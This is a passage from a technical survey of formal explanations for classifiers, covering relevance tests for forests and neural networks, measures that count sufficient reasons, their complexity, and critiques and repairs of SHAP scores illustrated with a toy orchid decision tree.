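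The obvious alternative is to write the whole problem as one quantified Boolean formula, stating directly that some set of features keeps the prediction unchanged whatever values the other features take. Huang, Izza and Marques-Silva compared two specialised solvers for such formulas with guess-and-check on nine small datasets, using forests of at most 30 trees. Guess-and-check never averaged more than 0.05 seconds. The other solvers were nearly as fast on some datasets, but on voting records one averaged 66.5 seconds for relevant features, compared with 0.01 for guess-and-check.

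The gap widened with 100 trees, a size people use in practice. On 18 datasets with 7 to 40 features, guess-and-check answered every question. Its average time per dataset ranged from 0.1 to 6.9 seconds when the feature was relevant and from 0.1 to 62 seconds when it was not. The 62-second average was for a dataset about textures, where neither specialised solver answered any of the 15 questions it attempted within the limit of 20 minutes per question.

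The learned clauses let the algorithm avoid checking most sets of features. In a chess endgame dataset with 36 features, about 34 billion sets contain a given feature, but the algorithm needed an average of 285 candidates to prove that a feature was relevant and 11,261 to prove that it was not. Over the 18 datasets, the share of relevant features ranged from 26% to 99%, so the test excludes most features in some forests and almost none in others.

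These forests had far fewer features than the SDD circuits, and Huang, Izza and Marques-Silva limited tree depth to between 4 and 6. The results support using the exact test for ordinary tables with a few dozen columns, but they don't show that it would work for forests with hundreds of features.

### Neural networks

The same loop would work in principle for a neural network, but each check of a candidate set needs a verifier, a program that tries to prove that no allowed change to the free inputs alters the prediction. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, show how much computation these checks still take. They compute a single sufficient set by the deletion procedure, which is easier than deciding relevance. They also let each pixel change only slightly, so the prediction is guaranteed only for images close to the original. Their method,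 FaVeX, tests pixels in batches where possible and reuses work from earlier checks.

The largest network tested by De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban has about 230,000 ReLU units and classifies small images. On three images of each kind, with a limit of 60 seconds per check, the standard procedure took an average of about four hours per handwritten digit and seven hours per colour photograph. For the digits it kept an average of 452 of the 784 pixels, all because the verifier ran out of time and none because it found a change that altered the prediction. The resulting sets are sufficient for the small changes considered but may contain many superfluous pixels. They say that sets with proven minimality are hard to compute for networks with more than tens of ReLU units.

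They therefore propose a different kind of explanation, which separates the pixels that the verifier could not resolve from those where it found a change of class. The search for such changes lets the unresolved pixels vary too. On the digits, this cut the average time to about 74 minutes and found class-changing inputs for 207 pixels per image. But to prove a pixel relevant, a witness needs both a class-changing input and a proof that the prediction was safe before that pixel became free. That proof may be missing while other pixels are unresolved.

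Proving that a sufficient reason is minimal would show that all its features are relevant. But to show that a feature is irrelevant, a solver has to rule out every set containing it as a minimal sufficient reason, and each candidate may need checks like the ones that ran out of time here. Based on the evidence from 2026, an exact relevance test is therefore feasible only for very small networks or ones with special structure.

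*Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, by Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), studies one such structure. A neural additive model computes a separate score from each feature and adds the scores up. Earlier work showed that a smallest sufficient reason for such a model can be found with a number of verifier calls linear in the number of features. Refaeli and colleagues prove that the problem becomes $\Sigma_2^P$-hard again once scores may depend on groups of features, even if the size of the groups is bounded. They recover practical methods when the groups overlap little, or when the explanation must meet a stricter condition than sufficiency.

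However, the subset-sum argument shows that deciding relevance is NP-hard even for linear classifiers, which are additive models where each score is a weight times a feature. Even when a network is simple enough that its smallest sufficient reasons are easy to find, it can be hard to decide whether a particular feature appears in at least one sufficient reason.

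## Counting how often a feature appears in sufficient reasons

A prediction can have hundreds of relevant features that are not necessary, and the two summary sets do nothing to tell these apart. Counting does. Write $\mathbb{A}$ for the set of all sufficient reasons for the prediction and $\mathbb{A}_i$ for the set of those that contain feature $i$. The share of feature $i$ is

$$\text{share}(i)=\frac{|\mathbb{A}_i|}{|\mathbb{A}|}.$$

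The fraction of sufficient reasons that contain a feature equals 1 exactly when the feature is necessary and 0 exactly when it is irrelevant. Audemard and colleagues introduced this fraction as "explanatory importance" and used it to draw heat maps of digit images, in which pixels with a larger share have a stronger colour. Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey (2023), in *On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation*, proposed the same fraction as "formal feature attribution". They point out that it is easy to explain to a non-expert as the percentage of explanations that use the feature. The plant $(1,1,1,1)$ has the sufficient reasons $\{1,4\}$ and $\{2,3,4\}$, so feature 4 has a share of 1 and the other three features have 1/2 each.

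### Two alternatives that favour short reasons

The share ignores the size of the reasons. Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey note that a feature found in many two-feature reasons is arguably more important than one found in equally many ten-feature reasons. Their weighted version gives each reason a total weight of 1 and splits it equally among its features:

$$\text{weighted share}(i)=\frac{1}{|\mathbb{A}|}\sum_{\mathcal{X}\in\mathbb{A}_i}\frac{1}{|\mathcal{X}|}.$$

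The weighted shares of all the features add up to 1. The plain shares add up to the average size of a reason.

*Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (Biradar, Izza and colleagues, 2023) derives nearly the same measures from the theory of voting power. A minimal winning coalition is a group of voters that can pass a motion but would fail if any one member left. Sufficient reasons correspond to these coalitions, with features in place of voters. The Holler-Packel index of a feature is the number of reasons that contain it, $|\mathbb{A}_i|$. The Deegan-Packel index is the sum of $1/|\mathcal{X}|$ over those reasons. Dividing these indices by the total number of reasons gives the share and the weighted share, respectively, so for any single prediction each index ranks the features in the same order as the corresponding share.

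Their third measure, the responsibility index, depends only on the smallest reason that contains the feature:

$$\rho(i)=\max_{\mathcal{X}\in\mathbb{A}_i}\frac{1}{|\mathcal{X}|},\qquad \rho(i)=0\ \text{ if } i \text{ is irrelevant}.$$

The rejected plant $(0,0,0,0)$, with the reasons $\{4\}$, $\{1,2\}$ and $\{1,3\}$, shows how far the three measures can disagree.

| Feature | Share | Weighted share | Responsibility |
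|---|---|---|---|
| 1, fragrant flowers | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 2, one or two leaves | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| 3, large flowers | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| 4, sympodial | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

Feature 1 ranks first by share because it appears in the most reasons, while feature 4 ranks first by responsibility because it guarantees the rejection by itself. The two features tie under the weighted share because feature 1 gets half the weight of each of two reasons and feature 4 gets all the weight of one.

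Responsibility is the coarsest of the three. It gives feature 1 the same score as features 2 and 3, although feature 1 occurs in twice as many reasons. It also doesn't distinguish necessary features from other features. At $(1,1,1,1)$, only feature 4 is necessary, but features 1 and 4 both score 1/2 because $\{1,4\}$ is the smallest reason containing either.

### The axioms behind each index

Biradar and colleagues justify each index by listing desirable properties and proving that no other score has them all. All three indices share two of these properties. Symmetry means renumbering the features does not change their scores, and Null Feature means an irrelevant feature scores 0.

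The Holler-Packel and Deegan-Packel indices also satisfy Minimal Monotonicity, which compares two predictions, possibly by different models. If every reason for the first prediction that contains feature $i$ is also a reason for the second, then $i$ must score at least as high for the second. So a feature keeps its score if the reasons containing it stay the same, even if other reasons change.

These two indices differ only in the total that the scores must add up to. For Holler-Packel it is the combined size of all the reasons, and for Deegan-Packel it is the number of reasons. The proof is by induction on the number of reasons. If there is a single reason with $k$ features, they must score equally by Symmetry, so each gets 1 if the total is $k$ and $1/k$ if the total is 1. Now suppose there are several reasons and feature $i$ is missing from at least one. Some other model has exactly the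 reasons that contain $i$. It has fewer reasons, so the score of $i$ for that model is already known, and by Minimal Monotonicity it is the same here. The remaining features are the necessary ones, and they must split the rest of the total equally.

This proof depends heavily on the required totals. Requiring scores to add up to the combined size of the reasons is close to requiring a count, so the theorem gives little help to someone with no prior view about the total.

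Responsibility has different axioms. Under Minimum Size Monotonicity, a feature's score depends on the smallest reason containing it and cannot fall as that reason gets smaller. Unit Efficiency gives a score of 1 to a feature whose only reason contains no other features. Under Contraction, if several relevant features are merged into one, the merged feature cannot score more than their combined score, and it must equal that score if the features form a smallest reason for each of them.

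Biradar and colleagues also prove that no score that always adds up to 1 across features can satisfy Symmetry, Null Feature and Minimal Monotonicity. If $\{1,2\}$ is the only reason, features 1 and 2 must get 1/2 each. Adding a second reason $\{3,4\}$ does not change the reasons that contain 1 or 2, so features 1 and 2 keep their scores. By the same argument, features 3 and 4 also get 1/2 each, and the total is 2. The weighted shares always add up to 1, so they violate Minimal Monotonicity. The plain shares violate it too.

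The difference between a feature's count and its share matters when comparing models. In an example from Biradar and colleagues, one model rejects a loan applicant for the reasons {age, credit}, {age, bank balance} and {bank balance, credit, purpose}. A second model rejects the same applicant for the first two reasons only. Age has a Holler-Packel index of 2 in both models, but its share is 2/3 in the first and 1 in the second. Both figures are informative, because the index shows that age appears in the same number of reasons in each model, and the share shows that it is necessary only in the second.

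They also tested the indices on a model built to hide its use of race. It predicted a defendant's risk score from race alone when the input was realistic, and from two made-up features when the input looked artificial. The Holler-Packel and Deegan-Packel indices each ranked race first for about 85% of defendants, and the responsibility index did so for 92%. LIME, which the model was designed to fool, never ranked race first. But the responsibility index also ranked each made-up feature first, usually in a tie, for 60% of defendants, compared with 16% for the other two indices.

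### Objections to the rankings

*From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores* (Létoffé, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives counterexamples to two of the indices. The counterexample to Holler-Packel is a prediction with the reasons $\{1\}$, $\{2,3,4,5,6\}$ and $\{2,3,4,5,7\}$. Features 2 to 5 each have a share of 2/3, while feature 1 has only 1/3, although it guarantees the prediction by itself. The counterexample to responsibility is a prediction with the reason $\{1,8\}$ and ten reasons that each consist of feature 2 and two of the features 3 to 7. Feature 2 is in ten of the eleven reasons but scores 1/3, while features 1 and 8 each score 1/2.

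The two objections rest on opposing intuitions, one favouring features in small reasons and the other favouring features in many reasons. The weighted share fits both, ranking feature 1 first in the first example (1/3 against 2/15) and feature 2 first in the second (10/33 against 1/22). Létoffé and colleagues concede that simple counterexamples to the Deegan-Packel index are harder to find.

A maze in Cuartas Granada, Ignatiev and Stuckey (2026), in *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions*, comes close to being one. A finite automaton reads a word one character at a time and accepts or rejects it. Here the characters are moves, and the automaton accepts a path that reaches the exit without hitting a wall. The features are the positions in the word, and the input space contains only words of the same length. One rejected path of 13 moves has eight sufficient reasons:

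$$\{13\},\ \{8,9\},\ \{8,10\},\ \{8,11\},\ \{7,11\},\ \{9,11\},\ \{10,11\},\ \{11,12\}.$$

The last move is a step to the right, which is enough on its own to make a 13-move path fail. Yet move 13 appears in only 1/8 of the sufficient reasons, while move 11 appears in 5/8, and Cuartas Granada and colleagues call move 11 the most important. Weighting by size does not reverse this order. Move 11 gets 5/16, move 8 gets 3/16 and move 13 gets 2/16, because enough two-feature reasons outweigh a single one-feature reason. Move 13, which has the highest responsibility, is more useful to someone who wants the shortest proof that the path fails.

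Shares also depend on how the data records a property. Suppose the orchid tree replaced "large flowers" with two features, long petals and wide petals, and required both. The plant with none of the properties would then have four reasons: $\{4\}$ and feature 1 paired with each of the other three features. Feature 1's share would rise from 2/3 to 3/4 and feature 4's would fall from 1/3 to 1/4, although the change does not involve fragrance or growth. The weighted tie would break in favour of feature 1, 3/8 to 1/4, while responsibility would stay the same.

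Létoffé and colleagues propose a further test. Sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations determine each other, so a score should rank the features in the same order whichever it counts. All three indices fail this test on the orchid function with its features renumbered. At $(1,1,1,1)$, feature 4 has the highest share of the sufficient reasons, but the contrastive explanations are $\{4\}$, $\{1,2\}$ and $\{1,3\}$, where feature 1 appears most often. This may not be a defect, since what guarantees a prediction and what could overturn it are different questions, but users need to know which list a ranking comes from.

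### Why counting is hard even for trees

For a decision tree, it is easy to tell whether a share is 0 or 1. Finding the exact value of a share between 0 and 1 is much harder, because counting a tree's sufficient reasons is #P-complete. The class #P consists of problems that involve counting the solutions to an NP problem, rather than deciding whether one exists. Yu, Farr and colleagues (2023), in *Anytime Approximate Formal Feature Attribution*, note that #P-hardness is usually seen as stronger evidence of difficulty than NP-hardness.

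Yu, Farr and colleagues study predictions whose contrastive explanations all have two features. If each feature is drawn as a point and each contrastive explanation as a line between two points, a sufficient reason is a minimal vertex cover, which is a set of points that touches every line but would miss one if any point were removed. Counting minimal vertex covers was already known to be #P-complete, so they conclude that computing the share of sufficient reasons that contain a given feature is #P-hard, even given the full list of contrastive explanations.

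A small decision tree can produce any graph of this kind. Suppose every feature of the instance is 1. The tree tests the features in order until it finds a 0, then tests only that feature's later neighbours in the graph, and outputs the other class if one of them is also 0. So changing the prediction requires changing two neighbouring features, and changing any such pair alone is enough. The contrastive explanations are therefore exactly the lines of the graph, and the tree needs at most one test per point and one per line.

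Computing a share exactly is as hard as counting minimal vertex covers. Suppose a graph has $N$ of them, and we add a new point with a line to every old point. Only one minimal cover of the new graph leaves out the new point, because it must then contain all the old ones. The others each consist of the new point and a minimal cover of the old graph, so there are $N$ of them. The new point's share is therefore $N/(N+1)$, and we can calculate $N$ from it. This argument relies on the exact fraction, so it does not rule out good approximations.

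Responsibility doesn't require counting, but it is also hard to compute. The highest responsibility of any feature is 1 divided by the size of the smallest sufficient reason, which is NP-hard to find for a tree.

### Features that occur together

The features' shares do not show which features occur together. At $(1,1,1,1)$, features 1, 2 and 3 each have a share of 1/2, but features 2 and 3 always occur together and features 1 and 2 never do. Capdevielle and Cifuentes proved that testing whether a group of any size occurs in one sufficient reason is NP-complete, even for a tree.

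The graph construction shows why. Given a satisfiability formula, the graph has a point for each clause and each literal, with lines joining each literal to its opposite and each clause to the literals in it. Some sufficient reason contains all the clause points exactly when the formula is satisfiable. In such a reason, no clause point is superfluous, so each has a line to a literal outside the reason. Two opposite literals cannot both be outside, because the reason would then miss the line between them. Making the outside literals true therefore satisfies every clause. Conversely, given a satisfying assignment, all the clauses and false literals together form such a reason.

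### Exact counting with a compiled circuit

Audemard and colleagues count a tree's sufficient reasons by building a formula whose solutions correspond one to one with them. For each path to the other class, they take the set of features on which the path conflicts with the instance. A variable $s_i$ is true when feature $i$ is in the reason. The formula requires every set to contain a chosen feature, and each chosen feature to be the only chosen one in at least one set, so that none is superfluous.

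A program called D4 compiles this formula into a d-DNNF circuit, where we can count solutions just by adding at the OR gates and multiplying at the AND gates. For the rejected plant $(0,0,0,0)$, the sets to hit are $\{1,4\}$ and $\{2,3,4\}$. If the reason contains feature 4, it can contain nothing else, which gives one solution. Otherwise, it must contain feature 1 and exactly one of 2 and 3, which gives $1\times 2$ solutions. The total is $1+2=3$. Repeating the count with $s_1$ fixed at 1 gives $0+2=2$, so feature 1 has a share of 2/3.

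The circuit can be exponentially larger than the tree, but the median time was at most a second on 87 of the 90 datasets that Audemard and colleagues tried. On the other three, between 15% and 34% of the predictions reached the 100-second limit.

### Estimates that improve with time

Other models may have no short list of sets to start from. Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey instead search for sufficient reasons one by one and calculate the shares among those found so far. The search repeats these steps:

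1. Find a minimal set $\mathcal{Y}$ that hits every sufficient reason found so far and contains no contrastive explanation already found. If there is none, the search is complete.
2. Check whether changing the features in $\mathcal{Y}$ can alter the prediction. If it can, $\mathcal{Y}$ is a contrastive explanation.
3. If it cannot, the features outside $\mathcal{Y}$ are sufficient. Reduce them to a sufficient reason, which must be new because $\mathcal{Y}$ hits all the earlier ones.

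For the rejected orchid, the search begins with the empty set and may first find $\{4\}$, so feature 4 has an estimated share of 1. It then tries $\mathcal{Y}=\{4\}$ and finds $\{1,3\}$, which lowers the estimate to 1/2. The set $\{1,4\}$ is a contrastive explanation, and trying $\{3,4\}$ gives the last reason, $\{1,2\}$. The estimate is now correct at 1/3, but the search must still check $\{2,3,4\}$ before it can stop.

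Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey tested the estimates on boosted trees that classify images of 10 by 10 pixels, which are small enough that they could also compute the exact shares for comparison. The error in the table is the sum of the differences over all 100 pixels. The rank correlation is Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated.

| Images | Error, 10 seconds | Error, 20 minutes | Rank correlation, 10 seconds | Rank correlation, 20 minutes |
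|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 1 and 3 | 5.74 | 2.67 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 4.16 | 1.01 | 0.52 | 0.89 |
| Chest X-rays | 5.37 | 1.64 | 0.58 | 0.92 |

The ranking was still rough after 10 seconds, but after 20 minutes the average error was under 0.03 per pixel. Exact shares couldn't be computed for images of 28 by 28 pixels, so Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey compared shorter runs with a two-hour run. After one hour, the rank correlation with the two-hour run was between 0.87 and 0.92. The estimates were settling down, but this comparison doesn't show how close they were to the true shares. The search doesn't pick reasons at random, so ordinary sampling statistics give no margin of error, and the researchers leave open whether the estimates always converge quickly. Some models need no estimates, such as logistic regression models with 13 or 16 features that predict whether a code change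 will introduce a defect. Computing their exact shares took less than a second per prediction.

The search above looks for contrastive explanations and finds sufficient reasons along the way. These sufficient reasons tend to be varied, which makes the early estimates good, but the search is slow to finish. Searching directly for sufficient reasons is faster to finish but gives worse early estimates. Yu, Farr and colleagues start with the first approach and switch to the second when the contrastive explanations become much smaller than the sufficient reasons or stop changing much in size. On 75 predictions about small images and short texts, the average time to reach exact shares was 19,312 seconds when searching for contrastive explanations, 3,255 when searching for sufficient reasons and 3,510 with the switch. Switching kept the good early estimates and took only slightly longer than searching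 for sufficient reasons throughout, but an exact answer still took about an hour on average.

Cuartas Granada and colleagues use the same kind of search for finite automata. Finding one sufficient reason takes polynomial time, but there can be exponentially many. Starting the search from the necessary positions, which the single-change test finds quickly, saved a great deal of time on an automaton with 30,590 states that detects malicious network traffic. Across their tests, which also included DNA sequences and mazes, words had an average of 50 sufficient reasons, and the searches that finished took about 20 seconds on average. In the maze tests, about 1,000 runs reached the ten-minute limit before finding every reason.

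## Relevance as a check on SHAP scores

SHAP, the most popular method for scoring features, calculates scores relative to the model's average output, whereas a feature's share is calculated from the sufficient reasons. SHAP can therefore give a non-zero score to a feature that is in no sufficient reason, and a score of zero to a feature that is in all of them.

### The orchid scores

SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members. A game gives every set $S$ of players a worth $\nu(S)$. If the players join one at a time in random order, a player's Shapley value is the average change in worth when that player joins. For $m$ players,

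$$\mathrm{Sv}(i)=\sum_{S\subseteq\mathcal{F}\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(m-|S|-1)!}{m!}\,\big[\nu(S\cup\{i\})-\nu(S)\big].$$

In SHAP the players are the features. As Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, set it out, the worth of $S$ is the model's average output over the inputs that agree with the instance on $S$:

$$\nu_e(S)=\mathbf{E}\big[\kappa(\mathbf{x})\mid x_i=v_i\text{ for all }i\in S\big].$$

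The orchid tree classifies the plant $(0,1,1,1)$ as a Cattleya although it lacks fragrance. The output is 1 for a Cattleya and 0 otherwise, and we assume all sixteen possible plants are equally likely. The table shows how fixing $x_1=0$ changes the average output for each set of features already fixed.

| Already fixed | Average, $x_1$ free | Average, $x_1=0$ | Change | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
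| none | 5/16 | 1/8 | −3/16 | 1/4 |
| {2} | 3/8 | 1/4 | −1/8 | 1/12 |
| {3} | 3/8 | 1/4 | −1/8 | 1/12 |
| {4} | 5/8 | 1/4 | −3/8 | 1/12 |
| {2,3} | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/12 |
| {2,4} | 3/4 | 1/2 | −1/4 | 1/12 |
| {3,4} | 3/4 | 1/2 | −1/4 | 1/12 |
| {2,3,4} | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |

The weighted changes add up to −9/64. The same calculation gives 15/64 each for features 2 and 3, and 23/64 for feature 4. The four scores sum to 11/16, the difference between this plant's output of 1 and the overall average of 5/16.

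Feature 1 is irrelevant here because the only sufficient reason is $\{2,3,4\}$. Its score is negative because a plant without fragrance is less likely to be a Cattleya when its leaves or flower size are unknown. Once both are known, fragrance makes no difference, as the two zeros in the table show. The SHAP score averages over all eight rows, including those that leave out facts about this plant.

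### The charge against SHAP

Huang and Marques-Silva object to this in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), arguing that a trustworthy score should at least be zero for irrelevant features, be nonzero for relevant ones, and never rank an irrelevant feature above a relevant one. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that SHAP can fail the first two requirements with any number of yes/no features from three up. With four or more, a single prediction can have both a relevant feature that scores zero and an irrelevant feature that does not.

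With three yes/no features, every case can be checked. There are 254 non-constant functions, each with eight possible instances and three features, which makes 6,096 combinations of function, instance and feature. The feature is irrelevant in 1,632 of these, and its exact SHAP score under uniform inputs is non-zero in 1,296 of them (79%). An irrelevant feature scores zero only when the function never uses it. In the 4,464 combinations where the feature is relevant, it scores zero in 192 (4%). For the same function and instance, an irrelevant feature never has a larger absolute score than a relevant one.

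With four features, an irrelevant feature can outrank a relevant one by SHAP score, even in the orchid tree. The tree rejects the plant $(0,0,0,1)$, which is sympodial but has none of the other properties. The sufficient reasons are $\{1,2\}$ and $\{1,3\}$, so feature 4 is irrelevant. The SHAP scores of features 1 to 4 are −67/192, −11/192, −11/192 and 29/192. Many people rank SHAP scores by absolute value, which puts feature 4 second, well ahead of features 2 and 3, which are relevant.

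A zero score can be even more misleading. Consider a classifier with four yes/no features that outputs 1 in two situations: when $x_1=1$ and the other three features are all equal, and when $x_1=0$ and they are not all equal. Changing $x_1$ changes the output at every possible input, so feature 1 is necessary for every prediction. Yet at $(1,1,1,1)$ its SHAP score is exactly zero. While $x_1$ is free, the average output is always 1/2. Fixing $x_1=1$ lowers the average to 1/4 if none or one of the other features is fixed, leaves it at 1/2 if two are, and raises it to 1 if all three are. The weighted changes cancel:

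$$\tfrac14\left(-\tfrac14\right)+\tfrac{3}{12}\left(-\tfrac14\right)+\tfrac{3}{12}(0)+\tfrac14\left(\tfrac12\right)=0.$$

### Models that predict numbers

Some of the early counterexamples had more than two classes, labelled with numbers such as 0, 1, 4 and 7, so the average output depends on an arbitrary choice of labels. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, acknowledge that critics may find such examples artificial and extend the criticism of SHAP scores to regression models, which predict a number. For these models, a set of features is sufficient if fixing their values keeps the output within a chosen tolerance of the prediction.

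Their simplest example has two yes/no features and a parameter $\alpha\neq 0$. The output is 1 whenever $x_1=1$. When $x_1=0$, it is $1-6\alpha$ if $x_2=0$ and $1+2\alpha$ if $x_2=1$. At the instance $(1,1)$, fixing $x_1$ guarantees the output, so for a small enough tolerance $\{1\}$ is the only sufficient reason. Yet feature 1 has a SHAP score of 0 and feature 2 has a score of $\alpha$. The choice of $\alpha$ can therefore give the irrelevant feature any non-zero score, positive or negative, without changing any output where $x_1=1$. Marques-Silva and his co-authors attribute the problem to the averages used in SHAP scores, which depend on outputs in parts of the input space that have no bearing on the prediction.

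Sudden jumps in the output are not to blame either. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva describe a model with two real-valued features whose output is Lipschitz-continuous, meaning that it can change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input. Its output is exactly 1 whenever $x_1=1$. At $(1,1)$, feature 1 again scores 0 and the irrelevant feature 2 scores 1/4. (The paper gives the second score as 1/2, which is correct for a parameter twice as large as the one it chooses.)

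Researchers designed all these regression models to produce the effect, so the examples prove that it can happen but do not show how often it happens in models trained on data.

### Errors of the software

All the scores so far are exact, so a better program would not change them. The SHAP software usually estimates scores from samples, which adds further errors.

Kar, Lorini and Masquelier (2026), in *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models*, found that SHAP can mark irrelevant pixels as relevant. Spiking networks pass on information as all-or-nothing pulses over a series of time steps. Theirs classify handwritten digits and have one hidden layer between the pixels and the output. Many pixels have no connection to that layer because the weights are zero, so they cannot affect the output and are certainly irrelevant. They counted a pixel as relevant according to SHAP if the absolute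 value of its score exceeded a threshold. On average, 47% of the pixels counted as relevant had no connection to the hidden layer.

| Samples | Unconnected pixels among those SHAP marked relevant | Average computing time |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 57.45% | 4.7 s |
| 100,000 | 46.34% | 38.3 s |
| 1,000,000 | 36.95% | 173.6 s |

This result is weak evidence about the exact SHAP score. If pixels vary independently, fixing an unconnected pixel never changes the average output, so its exact score is zero. The steady fall in the percentage as the sample grows also suggests estimation error. If pixels are correlated, an unconnected pixel carries information about connected ones, so its exact score could be non-zero. But larger samples would not remove that effect. The study is good evidence against relying on the software's estimates for hundreds of pixels, but it doesn't support the claim that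 the definition of the score is wrong.

### What an average effect can tell a user

The definition can reasonably be defended on the grounds that a SHAP score and a test for relevance measure different things. Someone who knows only part of a plant's description should think a Cattleya less likely on learning that it has no fragrance, and the score of −9/64 correctly measures the average size of that adjustment. A fact is relevant only if it can help guarantee the tree's prediction, and fragrance can change how likely a Cattleya is without doing that.

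*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) makes the general argument. It compares several meanings of "unimportant" for a feature: the model ignores it, it is statistically unrelated to the outcome, leaving it out does not worsen predictions, or changing it has no causal effect. The paper treats these as "different scientific questions rather than competing estimates of a single underlying quantity". A method should therefore be judged by the question it is meant to answer.

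One of Raskutti and colleagues' examples closely resembles the orchid case. Each of three variables equals the one before it plus random noise, and the outcome equals the third variable plus noise. Once the third variable is known, the first adds nothing to a prediction. But if sets of variables are valued by their predictive accuracy, the first still gets a non-zero Shapley value, because it improves predictions from sets that contain neither of the later variables. They conclude that such a score cannot be used to test whether a feature can be left out.

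This is a better defense of non-zero scores than of zeros. The Shapley value gives zero to a player who never changes the worth of any set, but Raskutti and colleagues point out that a player who does change it can also get zero, because positive and negative changes can cancel. In the four-feature example above, feature 1 changes the output at every input and still scores zero. According to Marques-Silva and his co-authors, earlier researchers took a zero to mean that the feature makes no contribution. That reading is wrong whether "contribution" refers to guarantees or to effects. It is unclear how much this matters in practice. Raskutti and colleagues, who discuss cancellation in a causal version of the score, know of no work showing that it is frequent in applications.

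The signs of the scores help only partly. At $(0,0,0,1)$, the positive score of feature 4 correctly shows that being sympodial favours "Cattleya", so a careful user would not give it as a reason for the rejection. But for the plant $(1,1,0,1)$, which the tree accepts, the only sufficient reason is $\{1,4\}$, because the leaves cannot help a plant with small flowers. Feature 2 is therefore irrelevant, yet its positive score of 5/192 supports the prediction, because the right leaves make a Cattleya more likely when the flower size is unknown.

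Other defenders accept that SHAP has limitations but point to its contributions to discoveries in science and business, and to the original paper's more than 34,000 citations by May 2025. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, who quote this defence, reply that popularity cannot establish rigour and that the most significant conclusions drawn with SHAP need reassessment. That demand is too broad if it covers every use. A scientist who uses average effects to find promising variables, and then tests them separately, doesn't need the scores to match sufficient reasons. But if a bank uses SHAP to tell an applicant which facts secured its decision, an irrelevant feature near the top of the ranking is a mistake.

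### Replacing the average with a test for sufficiency

The critics don't reject the Shapley value itself. Their repair keeps the formula and changes the worth of a set:

$$\nu_a(S)=\begin{cases}1&\text{if }S\text{ is sufficient for the prediction,}\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Létoffé and colleagues trace this idea to a 1954 measure of voting power by Shapley and Shubik, which depends on a voter's chance of being critical to a coalition's success. Here a feature is critical for an insufficient set if adding the feature makes the set sufficient. The enlarged set is a witness for the feature's relevance, so an irrelevant feature is never critical and scores zero. A relevant feature is critical for at least one set, and since adding a feature never makes a sufficient set insufficient, no negative change can cancel the positive ones. The repaired score is therefore zero exactly when the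 feature is irrelevant, and it doesn't depend on how the classes are numbered.

The Shapley value weights sets by their size. The Banzhaf index, another measure of voting power, weights them all equally:

$$\mathrm{Bz}(i)=\frac{1}{2^{m-1}}\sum_{S\subseteq\mathcal{F}\setminus\{i\}}\big[\nu_a(S\cup\{i\})-\nu_a(S)\big].$$

For the rejected plant $(0,0,0,1)$, both repairs correct the order of the features. The last column shows a third score, which uses contrastive explanations.

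| Feature | SHAP | Repaired Shapley | Banzhaf | Contrastive score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, fragrant flowers | −67/192 | 2/3 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| 2, one or two leaves | −11/192 | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 3, large flowers | −11/192 | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 4, sympodial | 29/192 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The repair discards some information. No score can be negative, so users can no longer see that being sympodial pulled towards the other class. All insufficient sets also have the same worth, even if fixing the features in one preserves the prediction for nearly every input and fixing those in another preserves it for hardly any.

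Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva (2025), in *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index*, address the second loss with the contrastive score. A set is now worth the fraction of contrastive explanations with which it shares a feature, so it earns partial credit for blocking some of the ways to change the prediction. With $\mathbb{C}$ as the set of all contrastive explanations, the Shapley value then simplifies to

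$$\frac{1}{|\mathbb{C}|}\sum_{\mathcal{Y}\in\mathbb{C},\ i\in\mathcal{Y}}\frac{1}{|\mathcal{Y}|}.$$

The plant $(0,0,0,1)$ has the contrastive explanations $\{1\}$ and $\{2,3\}$, which give the last column of the table. This score is also zero if and only if the feature is irrelevant. Another version gives more weight to contrastive explanations that cover more inputs of another class.

The Deegan-Packel index, the basis of the weighted share, fits the same pattern. *Shapley Revisited* (Bienvenu, Figueira and Lafourcade, 2025) studies which facts in a database are responsible for the answer to a query. Its counterparts of sufficient reasons are minimal supports, the minimal sets of facts that support the answer. If a set of facts is worth the number of minimal supports it contains, a fact's Shapley value is its Deegan-Packel index. Bienvenu and colleagues prefer such scores to those computed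 when each set is worth only 0 or 1, which they find hard to interpret because seemingly unrelated facts can affect how two facts compare. So the Shapley formula doesn't settle how to score features, since the choice lies mostly in what a set is worth.

### What the repair costs

If a score is zero exactly when a feature is irrelevant, we can decide relevance by computing the score, so computing it is at least as hard as deciding relevance. Computing such a score is therefore NP-hard for ordered decision diagrams, although exact SHAP scores for these diagrams take only polynomial time to compute if the features are independent.

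For decision trees, relevance is easy to decide and the unweighted contrastive score is easy to compute, because a tree's prediction has few contrastive explanations. The scores based on sufficiency are much harder to compute. The graph construction used to show that exact shares are hard to compute works here too, with all vertex covers in place of the minimal ones, because the sufficient sets are the vertex covers. If a graph with $n$ points has $N$ vertex covers, a new point joined to all the old ones is critical for every old cover except the one that contains all $n$ points, so its Banzhaf index is $(N-1)/2^n$. Computing the index exactly therefore gives $N$, and counting vertex covers is #P-complete. The repaired Shapley value is just as hard, because adding increasing numbers of necessary features to the tree changes the weights on covers of different sizes, which gives enough equations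 to recover the number of covers of each size.

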